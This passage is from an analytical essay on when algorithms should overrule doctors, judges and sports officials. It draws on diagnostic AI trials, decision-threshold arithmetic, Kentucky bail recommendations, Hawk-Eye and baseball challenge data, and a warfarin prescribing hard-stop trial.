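The systems described so far look for particular abnormalities in images. A language model can suggest what might be wrong from a patient's whole story, which is closer to an ordinary doctor's work. An early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* by Goh and colleagues (2024), gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

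As in the chest X-ray experiment, the doctors in that trial had access to a model that diagnosed better than they did, and they gained almost nothing from it. Some may have asked it narrow questions, as if it were a search engine, and others may have discounted answers that conflicted with their own. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because models have become much better and doctors have had two more years to get used to them.

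Later comparisons have also favoured AI. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a Harvard-led study in 2026 found that o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024, matched or surpassed well-trained doctors at emergency triage, choosing tests and managing cases. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary, reports that Google's AMIE has outperformed primary care doctors in diagnostic conversations, though it argues that AI should be a teammate rather than an autonomous doctor. Both systems are well behind the best current models. When a diagnosis is based on a full description of the case, it is no longer reasonable to assume that a doctor who disagrees with a leading model is probably right.

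A busy clinic may not have a full description of the case. The largest early test with real patients was at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without a tool built on an OpenAI model across 39,849 visits. The tool read the clinician's notes in the background and interrupted only if it detected a likely serious mistake. The clinician had to look at the warning, a forced second look, but could then carry on regardless.

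Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool's design probably explains part of the difference. Like the German safety net, it let people reach their own view first and flagged only possible mistakes. Clinicians also triggered fewer serious warnings over time, which suggests that they were learning from earlier ones.

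The study provides only limited evidence about who should make the final decision. OpenAI staff helped to run it. The reviewers judged written records, so they could not consider anything about a patient that the clinician had not written down. Patients' own reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the groups. Because clinicians could ignore every warning, the study shows the value of warnings but did not test letting AI override clinicians' decisions.

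### Choosing a treatment

Doctors and AI systems can also agree on a diagnosis but disagree about treatment, as in an example from Pozzi and colleagues. A 75-year-old with a history of stomach bleeding and kidney disease has a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. An imaginary but well-tested AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, would rather give no treatment and monitor the patient closely. Medical guidelines do not settle the question, and the patient is worried about blood thinners because of a bad experience with them.

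Suppose the drug would cut the chance of a dangerous clot from 4% to 1% but raise the chance of a serious bleed from 2% to 6%. Dr Parker and the system could accept all four figures and still disagree. One patient might fear another clot most, while a patient who had once nearly bled to death might rather accept the higher risk of a clot. No follow-up study could show that either patient had chosen wrongly. Pozzi and colleagues therefore say that accuracy is a less suitable measure for treatment recommendations than for diagnoses.

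If Dr Parker and the system disagree about the risk figures, and the system has a better record on such risks, there is a strong case for letting it correct Dr Parker. The patient's worry may also rest on a mistake, for instance if the earlier bleed had another cause. But there is no comparable case for letting the system decide how much the risks matter to the patient.

Some ethicists would call in a second doctor whenever doctor and machine disagree, but that might not help here either. She could check the estimates, but she knows no more than Dr Parker about what the patient would find acceptable. Pozzi and colleagues think some disagreements are worth exploring before anyone tries to resolve them, because both sides may be partly right. The system can also recommend a short course of blood thinners, which has a lower risk of bleeding. The disagreement might lead Dr Parker to offer that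 option, which neither he nor the system proposed at first.

### Losing the ability to disagree

A doctor's veto is little use if years of relying on AI have left her unable to judge a case alone. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced software that points out such growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

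That is a large drop in a short time among experienced doctors. However, the study was not a randomised trial, and the mix of patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have changed once clinics could choose which patients got it. Doctors may also have been less attentive without the software because they were used to its help, which is a different problem from losing a skill and probably easier to reverse. The study is a good reason to look for skill loss elsewhere, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how much to expect.

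Some doctors are relaxed about losing older skills. At the conference Tanner reports on, Nabil Chehade of MetroHealth, an Ohio hospital system, said he once worried about young surgeons who had trained on keyhole and robotic methods and did not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, they no longer needed to, because the technology could handle many of the complications.

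His comparison works for skills that a better tool makes unnecessary. The ability to check the tool is different, because its value depends on being independent of the tool. A surgeon can also usually tell when a keyhole operation is going badly, whereas a radiologist who misses a tumour that the software missed too sees an apparently normal scan. At the same event, Eric Poon of Duke Health raised the further problem of how to train the next generation. A doctor who learns with AI from the first day may never acquire the judgement that older colleagues risk losing.

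How a system presents its advice probably matters. Sokol and colleagues argue that most medical AI gives doctors a ready-made conclusion, which competes with their own judgement and limits independent reasoning. They would prefer tools that help doctors reason through a case. Systems that wait for the doctor's opinion before objecting, as the German alert and the Kenyan tool did, at least require the doctor to form one. However, the German system's "normal" tags gave radiologists less practice at forming their own opinions.

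A hospital could protect the skill more deliberately by choosing some scans at random and having radiologists record their opinion before seeing the software's result. This might delay patients' results slightly, but the software would still check every scan. If the hospital followed up the patients whose diagnoses were disputed, it would also have an up-to-date record of how often the radiologists and the software were each right when they disagreed. If radiologists were almost never right in some type of case, the hospital would have grounds to stop asking them to decide those cases. It would still need a few people who could read such scans unaided, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a later version of the software had become worse.

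## Which error is worse, and who decides

Whether to recall the next woman for tests depends partly on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to frighten someone healthy, so even a perfect record of who was right in past disagreements would not settle it.

### The decision threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the problem exists, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. "Cost" here includes fear and pain as well as money, and measures how much worse things turn out than they would have after the correct decision. Acting is a mistake only if the problem is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the problem is present, so its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. It is better to act when

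*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a false negative is relative to a false positive. If it is *k* times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + *k*).

Suppose a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm. A clinic should then recall any woman whose risk of cancer is above 1/11, or about 9%. Among 1,100 women at exactly that risk, 100 would have cancer. Recalling all of them would cause 1,000 false alarms. Recalling none would miss 100 cancers, which is equally harmful because each is as bad as ten false alarms.

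In a criminal trial, the false positive is usually the worse error. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Among defendants exactly at that threshold, one in 11 would be innocent. Anyone who finds this intolerable must think a wrongful conviction is more than ten times as bad, and a threshold of 99% implies that it is 99 times as bad.

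The formula also works backwards, from a decision to the ratio that would justify it. In the German screening study, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose images the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Those recalls were worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. In the London study, specialists sent home 2,400 women whom the software wanted to recall, and missed 93 cancers. Recalling them all would have been better if a missed cancer is more than about 25 times as bad. The best policy for each group therefore depends on the ratio:

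| How many times worse a missed cancer is | The 1,905 German women | The 2,400 London women |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | do not recall | do not recall |
| 50 | do not recall | recall |
| 100 | recall | recall |

At a ratio of 50, the software was right in both disputes. At 10 it was right only in Germany, and at 100 only in London. The London figure of 25 is probably too low, because the software often marked the wrong part of the breast, so a recall might not have found the tumour. But even perfect follow-up data could not show which row of the table is correct.

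### Agreeing about the risk

Suppose a doctor and an AI system both put a patient's risk of a dangerous illness at 20%. The doctor thinks missing the illness is ten times as bad as treating a healthy person, so her threshold for treatment is 9% and she wants to treat. The system's designers chose a ratio of three to one, which gives a threshold of 25%, so the system recommends waiting. If a needless treatment counts as 1 unit of harm, treating this patient has an expected harm of 0.8. Waiting has an expected harm of 2.0 by the doctor's ratio and 0.6 by the designers'.

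If the hospital lets the system overrule her, it imposes the designers' values on the patient without correcting a mistake. The system's accuracy doesn't justify overruling her, because she already accepts its prediction. The same would happen with every patient whose risk was between 9% and 25%.

A doctor and a system may disagree about both the patient's risk and how much worse one error is than the other. One test is to apply the doctor's threshold for treatment to the system's probability. Suppose the doctor puts the risk at 40%, and would treat at 20% but not at 5%. If the system puts the risk at 20%, she would treat even if she accepted its figure, so a better prediction gives the hospital no reason to stop her. If the system puts the risk at 5%, she would not treat on that figure. The dispute is then about the risk, and the system's record of accuracy matters. To use this test, a hospital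 would have to ask doctors for a probability as well as a decision.

### Telling skill from preference

Since doctors seldom state a ratio, researchers usually have to infer it from the doctors' decisions. A radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia unusually often may be more worried than most about missing it, or she may be bad at recognising it. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) separated these explanations using 5.5 million chest X-rays from US Veterans Health Administration emergency departments.

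X-rays went largely to whichever radiologist was available, so radiologists working in the same place at similar times saw similar patients. The researchers counted a miss when a patient went home without a diagnosis and came back with pneumonia within ten days. They could not count false alarms directly, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether she ever had pneumonia.

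Comparing radiologists with similar patients gets around this gap. Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, and *S* patients in each group have pneumonia. A radiologist's correct diagnoses are *S* minus her misses, and the rest of her diagnoses are false alarms:

| Radiologist | Diagnoses | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Adams | 90 | 5 | 95 − *S* |
| Dr Brown | 120 | 15 | 135 − *S* |

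Dr Brown has 40 more false alarms and ten more misses, whatever *S* is. A greater fear of missing pneumonia could explain the extra false alarms but not the extra misses, so she must be less skilled.

Among the real radiologists, too, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss it more often. Chan and colleagues then fitted a model in which radiologists differ in how accurately they judge a patient's condition, and each chooses the cut-off that suits her own ratio. The average radiologist treated a missed pneumonia as 6.71 times as bad as a needless diagnosis. The ratio was 5.60 at the 10th percentile of radiologists and 7.91 at the 90th, which correspond to thresholds of about 15% and 11%.

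Removing differences in skill among radiologists would have reduced the variation in their pneumonia diagnosis rates by 39% and in their miss rates by 78%. Removing differences in preference would have reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29%, with no significant effect on misses. Preferences therefore partly explained why radiologists made different decisions about similar patients, but explained little about who missed pneumonia.

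A hospital might respond to such variation by using software to hold all radiologists to the same cut-off for how suspicious an image must look before they make a diagnosis. In the researchers' simulations, a uniform cut-off reduced needless diagnoses but increased misses, and did more harm than good. When misses do serious harm, a less skilled radiologist is right to diagnose more of her doubtful cases. Improving skill helped much more. Combining two radiologists' readings closed 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis, assuming their errors were unrelated. Software that reads X-rays well might therefore help by adding skill, even where a uniform cut-off would do harm.

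The simulations used the average radiologist's ratio as the right one for society, and a uniform cut-off could do better if society's ratio were very different. A radiologist who misjudges her own skill will also choose the wrong cut-off, so an apparent preference in the model may be a mistake. The model also cannot distinguish concern for patients from fear of being sued.

### What a mistake costs the official

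A bail judge risks public blame for a bad release but seldom for a needless detention, which usually stays hidden. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) points out that other decision-makers have similar incentives. For example, a manager who rejects a good applicant never sees how well that person would have done the job.

Officials may weigh the two errors by a ratio they would not defend in public. Suppose citizens think a release that goes wrong is three times as bad as a needless detention. That ratio implies detaining defendants whose risk is above 25%. If blame makes the bad release nine times as bad for the judge, she will detain anyone above 10%. Overruling her decision to detain a defendant with a 15% risk would bring the outcome closer to the citizens' values, provided that somebody has established what those values are.

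Albright's study of Kentucky is good evidence that such consequences affect judges. Judges could already learn a defendant's risk level before the 2011 law, and the state did not change how it calculated risk. If the law's recommendation mattered only as information, it should have made no difference. If it reduced the consequences judges faced for a lenient mistake, they should have become more lenient towards the defendants it covered.

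Judges did become more lenient. In a sample of about 131,000 cases, the rate of release without money bail among low- and moderate-risk defendants, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend among high-risk defendants. Albright then compared people just below and just above the high-risk cut-off. Those just below it were 6.5 points more likely to be released without money bail before the law, and 12.7 points more likely afterwards. The increase of 6.2 points, on a base of 16%, is an estimate of the recommendation's own effect. That effect could be as low as 4.6 points, because the law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which judges had apparently considered in only about 80% of cases before.

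The most convincing cases involved people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new from hearing that such a person was "low risk", yet the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's 2025 draft attributed the change to judges being able to share the blame for a bad release with the legislature. The latest version claims more broadly that recommendations change the downsides of certain decisions, and so work "through preferences as well as predictions". The broader claim is safer because the data do not show what the judges were thinking. Some may have feared blame less, but others may have taken the law as a statement of what the public wanted, or disliked having to give a reason for refusing.

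A recommendation can also make officials too cautious. McLaughlin and Spiess model someone who suffers an extra personal loss, Δ, if she takes a risk against the algorithm's advice and it goes badly. When the algorithm advises detention, her threshold for detaining falls from C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) to C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN + Δ). If a judge shares the citizens' ratio of three to one, and Δ is six times the loss from a needless detention, her threshold drops from 25% to 10%. If she then learns something reassuring from a defendant and puts his risk at 15%, having considered the algorithm's advice, she will still jail him, although by her own values and the designer's he should go free.

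The advice then wastes the judge's private information. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings people would decide better without advice. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't measure Δ, but it fits Angelova and colleagues' finding that, just before an election, judges became more likely to follow advice to detain.

One proposed remedy is to withhold the advice when the algorithm is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a version of this with clinicians who treated imaginary patients in respiratory failure. Withholding uncertain predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians left more conditions untreated, which may be the more dangerous error. The mix of mistakes tennis umpires made also changed once cameras could overturn their calls.

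A hospital that makes an algorithm's advice binding may also need to change the cut-off for recommending treatment. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the person and the algorithm have unrelated information, and the best cut-off for advice is 50% however bad each error is, because the person can take that into account herself. When the algorithm decides alone, the cut-off has to reflect how bad each error is. If a missed illness is ten times as bad as a needless treatment, it should be 9%. A hospital that kept the 50% cut-off would leave a patient with a 40% risk of illness untreated.

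McLaughlin and Spiess add that pressure to follow advice can improve decisions if the official and the designer already disagreed about how bad each kind of error is. Kentucky's legislature wanted more releases than judges were granting, so the pressure helped by the legislature's standards. Whether it was a real improvement depends on whether the legislature's weighting of the errors should prevail over the judges'.

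### Who may set the ratio

The case for letting legislators decide which error is worse is strongest where the two errors harm different people. A needless detention harms the defendant, while a bad release may harm a stranger, and neither person can fairly choose for both. Legislators can debate the question in public, and voters can remove them.

Kentucky also had a programme that automatically released people without bail if they were arrested for low-level offences. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that it cut the total time spent in detention by 43% and raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points, with no clear effect on new arrests. Researchers can measure these effects, but whether the reduction in detention was worth the extra missed court dates is a political question.

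If a legislature only recommends a decision, its ratio may have a limited effect. The American Constitution Society calculated that if Kentucky's judges had always followed the 2011 recommendation, the pretrial release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%. The Intercept (2020) reported that release without money bail rose by 13 points at first, but that more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

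Supporters of machine override could conclude that only a binding rule would put the legislature's values into effect. But some judges may have returned to their old habits for good reasons, such as facts the score left out. Elected legislators also face some of the same lopsided blame as judges, since a murder by someone released under their law will get more attention than many needless detentions.

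Professions have a claim to decide because they know more about what each error does to people. Few legislators could say how dangerous an untreated pneumonia is, and the answer changes as treatments improve. A profession can also adjust its advice for differences in skill, which matters if a uniform cut-off does harm. The radiologists' ratios were fairly similar, perhaps because they had learned something about the harm each error does. But they may also agree because they had the same training or the same fear of lawsuits, and patients might weigh the errors differently.

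Developers often set the ratio by default, because a product needs some cut-off before anyone can use it. They can also test how people respond to a cut-off. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that an early version of the Kenyan clinics' tool gave too many serious warnings about missing details in a patient's history. Clinicians may begin to ignore a tool that warns them too often, so the best cut-off for an alert depends partly on how many warnings they will tolerate.

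In Kenya, that cut-off depended mainly on the wording of the language model's instructions. A cut-off set this way may not exist as a number that a patient or regulator could question. A developer may also choose whatever ratio sells best or attracts the least blame.

It would be better for developers to publish results for several ratios of harm between the two errors and let someone else choose among them. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) examines whether to offer a donated kidney in the usual order or outside it. It evaluates policies at seven ratios fixed in advance, from 0.1 to 9. The corresponding thresholds fall from 91% to 10%, so a prediction of 50% could support either decision, depending on the ratio.

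A patient has the best claim to decide which error is worse when she would bear the harm of either. If she would accept 30 needless recalls to avoid one missed cancer, her threshold for recall is a 1 in 31 chance of cancer, or about 3%. If she would accept only five, it is about 17%. Software could apply her threshold more consistently than a doctor could. It might even protect her from a doctor who ordered scans out of fear of a lawsuit, because overruling that doctor would enforce her values.

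However, few people have such a number ready, and their answer may depend on how someone asks the question. Patients' choices can also affect others. A woman who wants a recall at a risk of 0.1% may take an appointment from someone who needs it more, and a man who declines treatment for tuberculosis may infect his family. A public body could therefore set limits and let patients choose within them. A national breast-screening programme might recall women at a risk of 5% by default, but let each woman choose any threshold between 3% and 10%. A woman who had already had a frightening false alarm could then choose 10%.

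## How people change once a machine can reverse or block them

Before letting a machine overrule people, a hospital or court can test the idea on past decisions, as Eisemann and colleagues did for breast screening and Kleinberg and colleagues did for bail. Such tests assume that people would have made the same decisions if they had known a machine could overrule them.

People may make decisions differently once a machine can overrule them. A radiologist who expects software to catch her mistakes might take less care, or she might take more if her colleagues will hear about each correction. She might also start to avoid the kind of mistake that is more awkward to have reversed. The best evidence comes from professional tennis.

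### Why tennis is a clean test

A tennis ball lands either in or out, and calling it doesn't require weighing one person's interests against another's. Officials have almost no private information. Hawk-Eye's cameras tracked every ball, including those whose calls no player challenged, so researchers don't face the missing outcomes that make bail hard to study. At some tournaments the cameras were recording before players could challenge calls, so researchers can use the same system to measure officials' accuracy with and without the threat of reversal.

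Almog and colleagues used records of 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008. Players could challenge calls in 589 of these matches but not in the other 109. The records gave the position of each bounce and the winner of each point, but not the officials' original calls, so the researchers had to infer them. For instance, if a player hit the ball out and still won the point, an official must have wrongly called it in. The researchers also matched the records to a list of challenges, and video of 144 challenges showed that they had matched 136 to the correct point.

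The cameras have an average error of 3.6 mm, which is small compared with a 67 mm ball but can matter for balls that land within a few millimetres of the line. A more serious weakness is that tournaments did not adopt the system at random. Nearly all the matches without review were played before those with it, so something else might have changed in between. A leading official from the period told the researchers that training, assessment and instructions to line judges had stayed much the same.

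### More close balls called in

Officials became more willing to call a close ball in once players could challenge their calls. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share that officials wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

The second figure could easily be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 11 points to a rise of four. The overall shift is better supported. Mistaken "out" calls fell by 7.7 points for balls between 20 and 40 mm inside the line, and the change just outside the line differed from the average change in those two bands inside it by 14.5 points (p = 0.034). But when Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments they had observed both with and without review, the difference shrank to 10.2 points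 and was no longer statistically significant.

There was no evidence that officials became careless because the cameras would catch their mistakes. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the share of wrong first calls was 1.1 percentage points lower with camera review. That fall could be due to chance, but the estimate is precise enough to make a rise of more than about half a percentage point unlikely.

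These figures come from the November 2026 version. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) reported from an earlier draft that officials' mistake rate had dropped by 8%. The new estimate is about the same size, but Almog and colleagues no longer treat it as an established improvement.

The effect also differed between serves and other shots. On serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, officials' mistake rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, or nearly a quarter. On other shots within 100 mm, it fell by 2.3 points, though the evidence for that fall is weaker. This may be because officials already watched serves as closely as they could, since they knew when and roughly where the ball would land. If so, the threat of reversal could make them pay more attention to other shots, but on a fast serve it could only change which call they favoured when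 unsure.

### One reversal is more awkward than the other

Suppose an official calls a ball in, the players finish the rally, and the cameras show that it was out. The point normally goes to the player who challenged. If the official calls a ball out, the rally stops at once, and the players can't resume it if the cameras show that the ball was in. The chair umpire then has to judge whether the call hindered play and either award the point or order a replay, and the players may dispute that ruling too.

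An official who is unsure can avoid this second argument by saying "in". Because a mistaken "out" has become worse for the official, the decision threshold for calling a ball in falls to a lower probability that it was in. Players' challenges corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls and only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls, yet officials made more mistaken "in" calls. They were therefore not simply avoiding the mistake that review was more likely to expose.

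Officials' calls within matches fit this explanation. After the cameras reversed a call, officials leaned away from the mistake they had just made, and did so more strongly after a mistaken "out". They were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later close balls in after an "out" call was reversed than after one was upheld. The corresponding shift towards "out" after a mistaken "in" was 6.7 points and could have been due to chance. Because players choose which calls to challenge, these comparisons suggest a cause but don't establish it.

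Seeing their mistakes on a stadium screen may also have taught officials that they had been calling too many balls out. Research on vision suggests that people tend to misjudge where a fast ball bounces, and before review officials called only 42.8% of the closest balls in. With review, they called 49.0% in. But learning alone should have made them more accurate, and on the closest serves they became less accurate.

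### What review is worth when people respond to it

A tournament deciding whether to pay for Hawk-Eye might count officials' past mistakes, estimate how many the cameras would have corrected, and value those corrections. Almog and colleagues compare this with a calculation that uses the mistakes officials made once Hawk-Eye could review their calls.

For each type of mistake, let *E*⁰ be the share of calls that officials get wrong without review and *E*¹ the share they get wrong with it. Review corrects a share η of the mistakes. A mistake that stands causes a loss *w*, and a corrected one still leaves a remedy cost *k*, such as the unfairness of replaying a point that a player was about to win. With review in place, the average cost of an initial mistake is

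ℓ = (1 − η)*w* + η*k*

If officials don't change how they make calls, review saves *E*⁰*w* − *E*⁰ℓ per call. If they do, it saves *E*⁰*w* − *E*¹ℓ. The tournament calculates the saving separately for mistaken "in" and "out" calls, adds the two, and buys the system if the total is more than the price per call.

The table gives figures per 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of the line. Unlike the earlier estimates, these figures are not statistically adjusted.

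| Per 100 close calls | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First calls wrong, without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.89 |
| First calls wrong, with review | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.46 |
| Still wrong after correction, if officials had not changed | 3.71 | 6.49 | 10.20 |
| Still wrong after correction, as observed | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

Suppose that both types of mistake are equally bad and that correcting them costs nothing. By the simple calculation, review then removes 3.68 mistakes per 100 calls (13.89 minus 10.20, with rounding). The actual reduction was 4.86, so a tournament that ignored how officials respond to review would undervalue the system. It could justify spending about 32% more on the system than the simple calculation suggests.

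Because officials changed their behaviour, 0.39 more mistaken "in" calls and 1.57 fewer mistaken "out" calls were left standing than the simple calculation predicts. That is fewer mistakes in total, but if one mistaken "in" is more than about four times (1.57 ÷ 0.39) as bad as one mistaken "out", the extra harm outweighs the benefit and the simple calculation overstates the value of review.

Overstating the value of a review system can lead an organisation to buy one that costs more than it saves. Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 per court for a week, or $80 per close call if there are 625 of them. An organisation might put the loss from a mistaken "in" at $4,000 and from a mistaken "out" at $400. If it ignores how officials respond to the system, it will estimate a saving of about $83 per call and buy it. Allowing for those responses, the saving is about $74, which is less than the cost, so it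 should not buy.

The burden of correcting mistakes matters just as much. If it is as great as the harm from leaving them alone, corrections have no net benefit. Review could then help only by making people more accurate in the first place, which in these raw figures amounts to about 1.4 fewer mistakes per 100 calls. Corrections are unlikely to be that burdensome in tennis, but this is easy to imagine elsewhere. For example, a machine that frees a wrongly detained defendant after a month corrects the judge's decision but doesn't give him back the job he lost.

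In medicine and bail, it is ordinary to treat one kind of mistake as four times as bad as the other, though few people would say this of wrong line calls in tennis. The radiologists that Chan and colleagues studied treated a missed pneumonia as nearly seven times as bad as a needless diagnosis. We cannot predict the size of radiologists' response from that of tennis officials, so the figure of four does not apply to them. A hospital would have to measure how its own doctors' mistakes changed.

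The direction of the change may not carry over to other settings either, because it depends on which reversals embarrass people. David Almog told Kellogg Insight that judges might release fewer people if an algorithm could overturn their decisions to release anyone it rated too dangerous. The court would then need to count the extra detentions among the algorithm's drawbacks, even though the judges had ordered them.

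### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball, North America's top professional league, introduced a similar arrangement in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire calls a strike, which counts against the batter, if he judges that the ball passed through the strike zone, an imaginary rectangle over home plate. Otherwise he calls a ball, which counts in the batter's favour. The batter, pitcher or catcher may now challenge the call, and cameras determine the final call. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps a challenge that succeeds.

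The league ran trials for seven years before choosing this system. According to *Inside Baseball* (2026), 47% of fans in a 2024 survey preferred challenges, 30% preferred human umpires alone and 23% wanted machines to make every call. Players and managers also strongly preferred challenges to full automation.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, examined 8,447 challenges from the first season, up to late August. The cameras overturned the umpire's call in 53.6% of them. The researchers also compared umpires' first calls with those from the previous 11 seasons, after placing all the pitches on one fixed strike zone.

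As in tennis, the mix of mistakes changed. Umpires had long called strikes on many pitches that passed just outside the zone. In 2026 they did this much less, and the drop was larger than the existing trend predicted. For the most common type of fastball, they called strikes on 41.9% of pitches just outside the zone in earlier seasons and 25.0% in 2026. Their error rate on fastballs just inside the zone stayed at about 15%. For changeups, which are slower pitches meant to deceive the batter, that rate rose from 13.3% to 18.1%. So umpires seem to have moved the edge of the zone inwards without becoming much better at seeing exactly where a pitch went.

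The league also changed its definition of the strike zone that year, which makes the cause unclear. Umpires may have moved the edge to avoid public reversals, or because the official edge had moved. All umpires came under the new system at once, so there is no comparison group to separate the two explanations.

Reversals within a game are better evidence that correction itself changes umpires' calls. After the cameras changed a ball to a strike, the umpire was more likely to call strikes near that edge of the zone for the rest of the game than umpires whose calls the cameras had upheld. There was no detectable change at the other edges. The effect was no longer detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, though a small one may have remained. This looks more like a brief adjustment than lasting improvement. A hospital that expects doctors to learn from being overruled should check whether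 the change lasts until their next shift.

Another baseball study, summarised by Almog and colleagues, suggests that the pressure comes partly from who is likely to object. Constantine Michopoulos and colleagues found that an umpire's standard for calling a strike could shift during a game when the two sides put unequal pressure on the umpire through challenges. A similar response would be worrying in a court or clinic. If people with lawyers challenged decisions far more often than people without them, officials might start favouring those with lawyers even in cases that nobody challenged.

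Star batters seem to have lost an advantage. Before 2026, umpires tended to help well-known batters by giving them a smaller strike zone. Lee and colleagues found that the difference between stars and other batters narrowed in 2026. Machine review could discourage favouritism even in calls that no one checks, which is one of its more attractive possibilities. Here too, though, the new zone may have caused the change.

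Review corrects only the mistakes that somebody challenges, and baseball players left many unchallenged. When an umpire called a strike on a pitch that missed the strike zone by one to three inches, the batting side challenged between about 19% and 30% of the time. The fielding side challenged similar mistakes against it between 31% and 65% of the time. Players had to decide immediately from what they had seen, without the camera's measurements. A patient deciding whether to challenge a diagnosis usually has much less information.

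### When the cameras were off at Wimbledon

Wimbledon used line judges and challenges from 2007 to 2024. In 2025 it replaced the line judges with cameras that call every ball automatically. On 6 July, during Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova's Centre Court match against Sonay Kartal, somebody switched the system off by mistake, and it stayed off for three points. The Associated Press's *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025) gives the tournament's account of what followed.

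The umpire, Nico Helwerth, made his own rulings on the first two points. On the third, Kartal hit a ball that clearly landed out, and no call came. Pavlyuchenkova would have won the game if Helwerth had ruled the ball out. He stopped play and, after a delay, ordered the point replayed, and Kartal won the game. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her after the match that he had thought the ball was out. Two other officials had not told him that the system was down, though doing so was part of their job.

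Helwerth had the authority to make the call and apparently the right opinion, but he didn't act on it. Sally Bolton, the club's chief executive, assumed he felt he hadn't seen the ball properly. An umpire who relies on a machine for every line may watch the lines less closely or trust his own eyes less. One incident can't establish this, and his rulings on the two earlier points count against it. But the incident does show that giving people the power to step in is not enough if nobody tells them when they need to use it.

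Feng Li, a professor of information management whose commentary appears under Armstrong (2025), points out that Wimbledon kept 80 former line judges on court as assistants but gave them no power to make calls. One of them might have settled the matter immediately. Li thinks the arrangement left the tournament with no immediate way to correct the error when the technology failed.

The umpire's decision to replay the point also hurt Pavlyuchenkova, who had won it and could now only try to win it again. She went on to win the set and the match, which limited the damage. Helwerth had time to stop play, but a pilot may not have time to respond if a computer takes over the flight controls.

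### A block on two drugs

In tennis and baseball, the machine can reverse a decision after a person has made it, whereas a hard stop blocks a doctor as she tries to treat a patient. Between August 2006 and February 2007, Brian Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested something very close to a hard stop in a randomised trial at two hospitals.

The trial tested a block on prescribing two drugs together: warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding much more likely in people taking warfarin. Strom told Penn Medicine that this was one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter." When a clinician in the intervention group tried to order one drug for a patient taking the other, the computer blocked the order. According to HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*, the clinician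 could override the block only by entering the prevention of a type of pneumonia as the reason or by phoning the pharmacist. In the control group, pharmacists phoned clinicians about the combination, as they had before the trial.

The block changed a far larger share of orders than a phone call did. An alert counted as a success if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the intervention group, which had the block, and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group, which had the phone call.

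However, four patients in the intervention group had to wait for a drug they needed at once, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, the delays harmed none of them, but the ethics board stopped the trial early. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) records that the hospitals then abandoned the block and went back to phone calls from pharmacists.

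The same ethics board had at first objected to the trial for the opposite reason. It thought the block was so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the control group would be wrong.

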